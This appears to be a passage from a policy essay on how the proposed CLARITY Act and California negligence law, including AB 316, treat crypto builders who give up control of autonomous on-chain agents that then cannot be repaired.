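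The CLARITY Act would add a financial reward for giving up control. Under the Senate's July text, founders and other insiders would have to hold certain tokens for 12 months before selling them, but for only six months once the system was certified as free of coordinated control. The certification would take effect after 90 days unless the SEC denied it.

The same text would also make it easier to keep some emergency powers. A security council could respond to a documented cyberattack or imminent threat without counting as in control for that reason alone. Its powers would have to be temporary, limited and disclosed in advance. No single member could hold them, and the council could not use them for unrelated upgrades. This would suit guardians who can pause an agent during a theft, but it might not have covered Compound's faulty rewards or Aave's wrong price, because neither began with an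 attack. A builder could instead leave repairs to a token vote, but that can be slow, as it was at Compound.

In its *NSA Letter to Senate on CLARITY Act* (2026), the National Sheriffs' Association objected that the bill would exempt fully decentralised services from money-laundering rules even though criminals would use them. Crypto in America reported that the association later became neutral, while two prosecutors' groups still opposed the protection for developers who do not control users' money. These groups were worried about crime rather than lost repairs, but the exemption they criticised also applies only to those without control.

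Builders who give up control of an agent may still have been negligent in launching one that nobody can correct. The duty would come from the decision to launch, so destroying the key afterwards would not remove it. Under California's general rule, quoted in a California Legislature (2025) analysis, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. AB 316 applies to whoever "developed" an AI system, and its text has no exception for developers who later give up control.

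Such a claim faces serious obstacles. California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides had a special relationship. A depositor the designer invited to entrust money to the agent would have a better argument than a stranger who bought its token. The designer could also reply that fixed rules protect depositors from stolen keys, which may matter more than the power to repair faults if faults are rare enough.

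No court appears to have held that launching software without any means of repair was negligent in itself. Evidence for the perverse effect is also thin, because no study appears to have measured how often builders give up their keys for legal reasons. The founders' reported statement in the Ooki case is direct evidence of this motive, but it comes from only one company. Researchers could test for the effect by counting how many projects give up their upgrade keys before and after a control-based law takes effect, and comparing them with similar projects outside the law's reach.

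If courts did accept the negligence argument, the outcome would probably depend on what the designer had done before giving up control. A designer who had tested a short program for years and given depositors a way to withdraw without anyone's approval would have a strong defence. Putting $100 million into code released a month earlier and then destroying the only key that could repair it would be much harder to defend.
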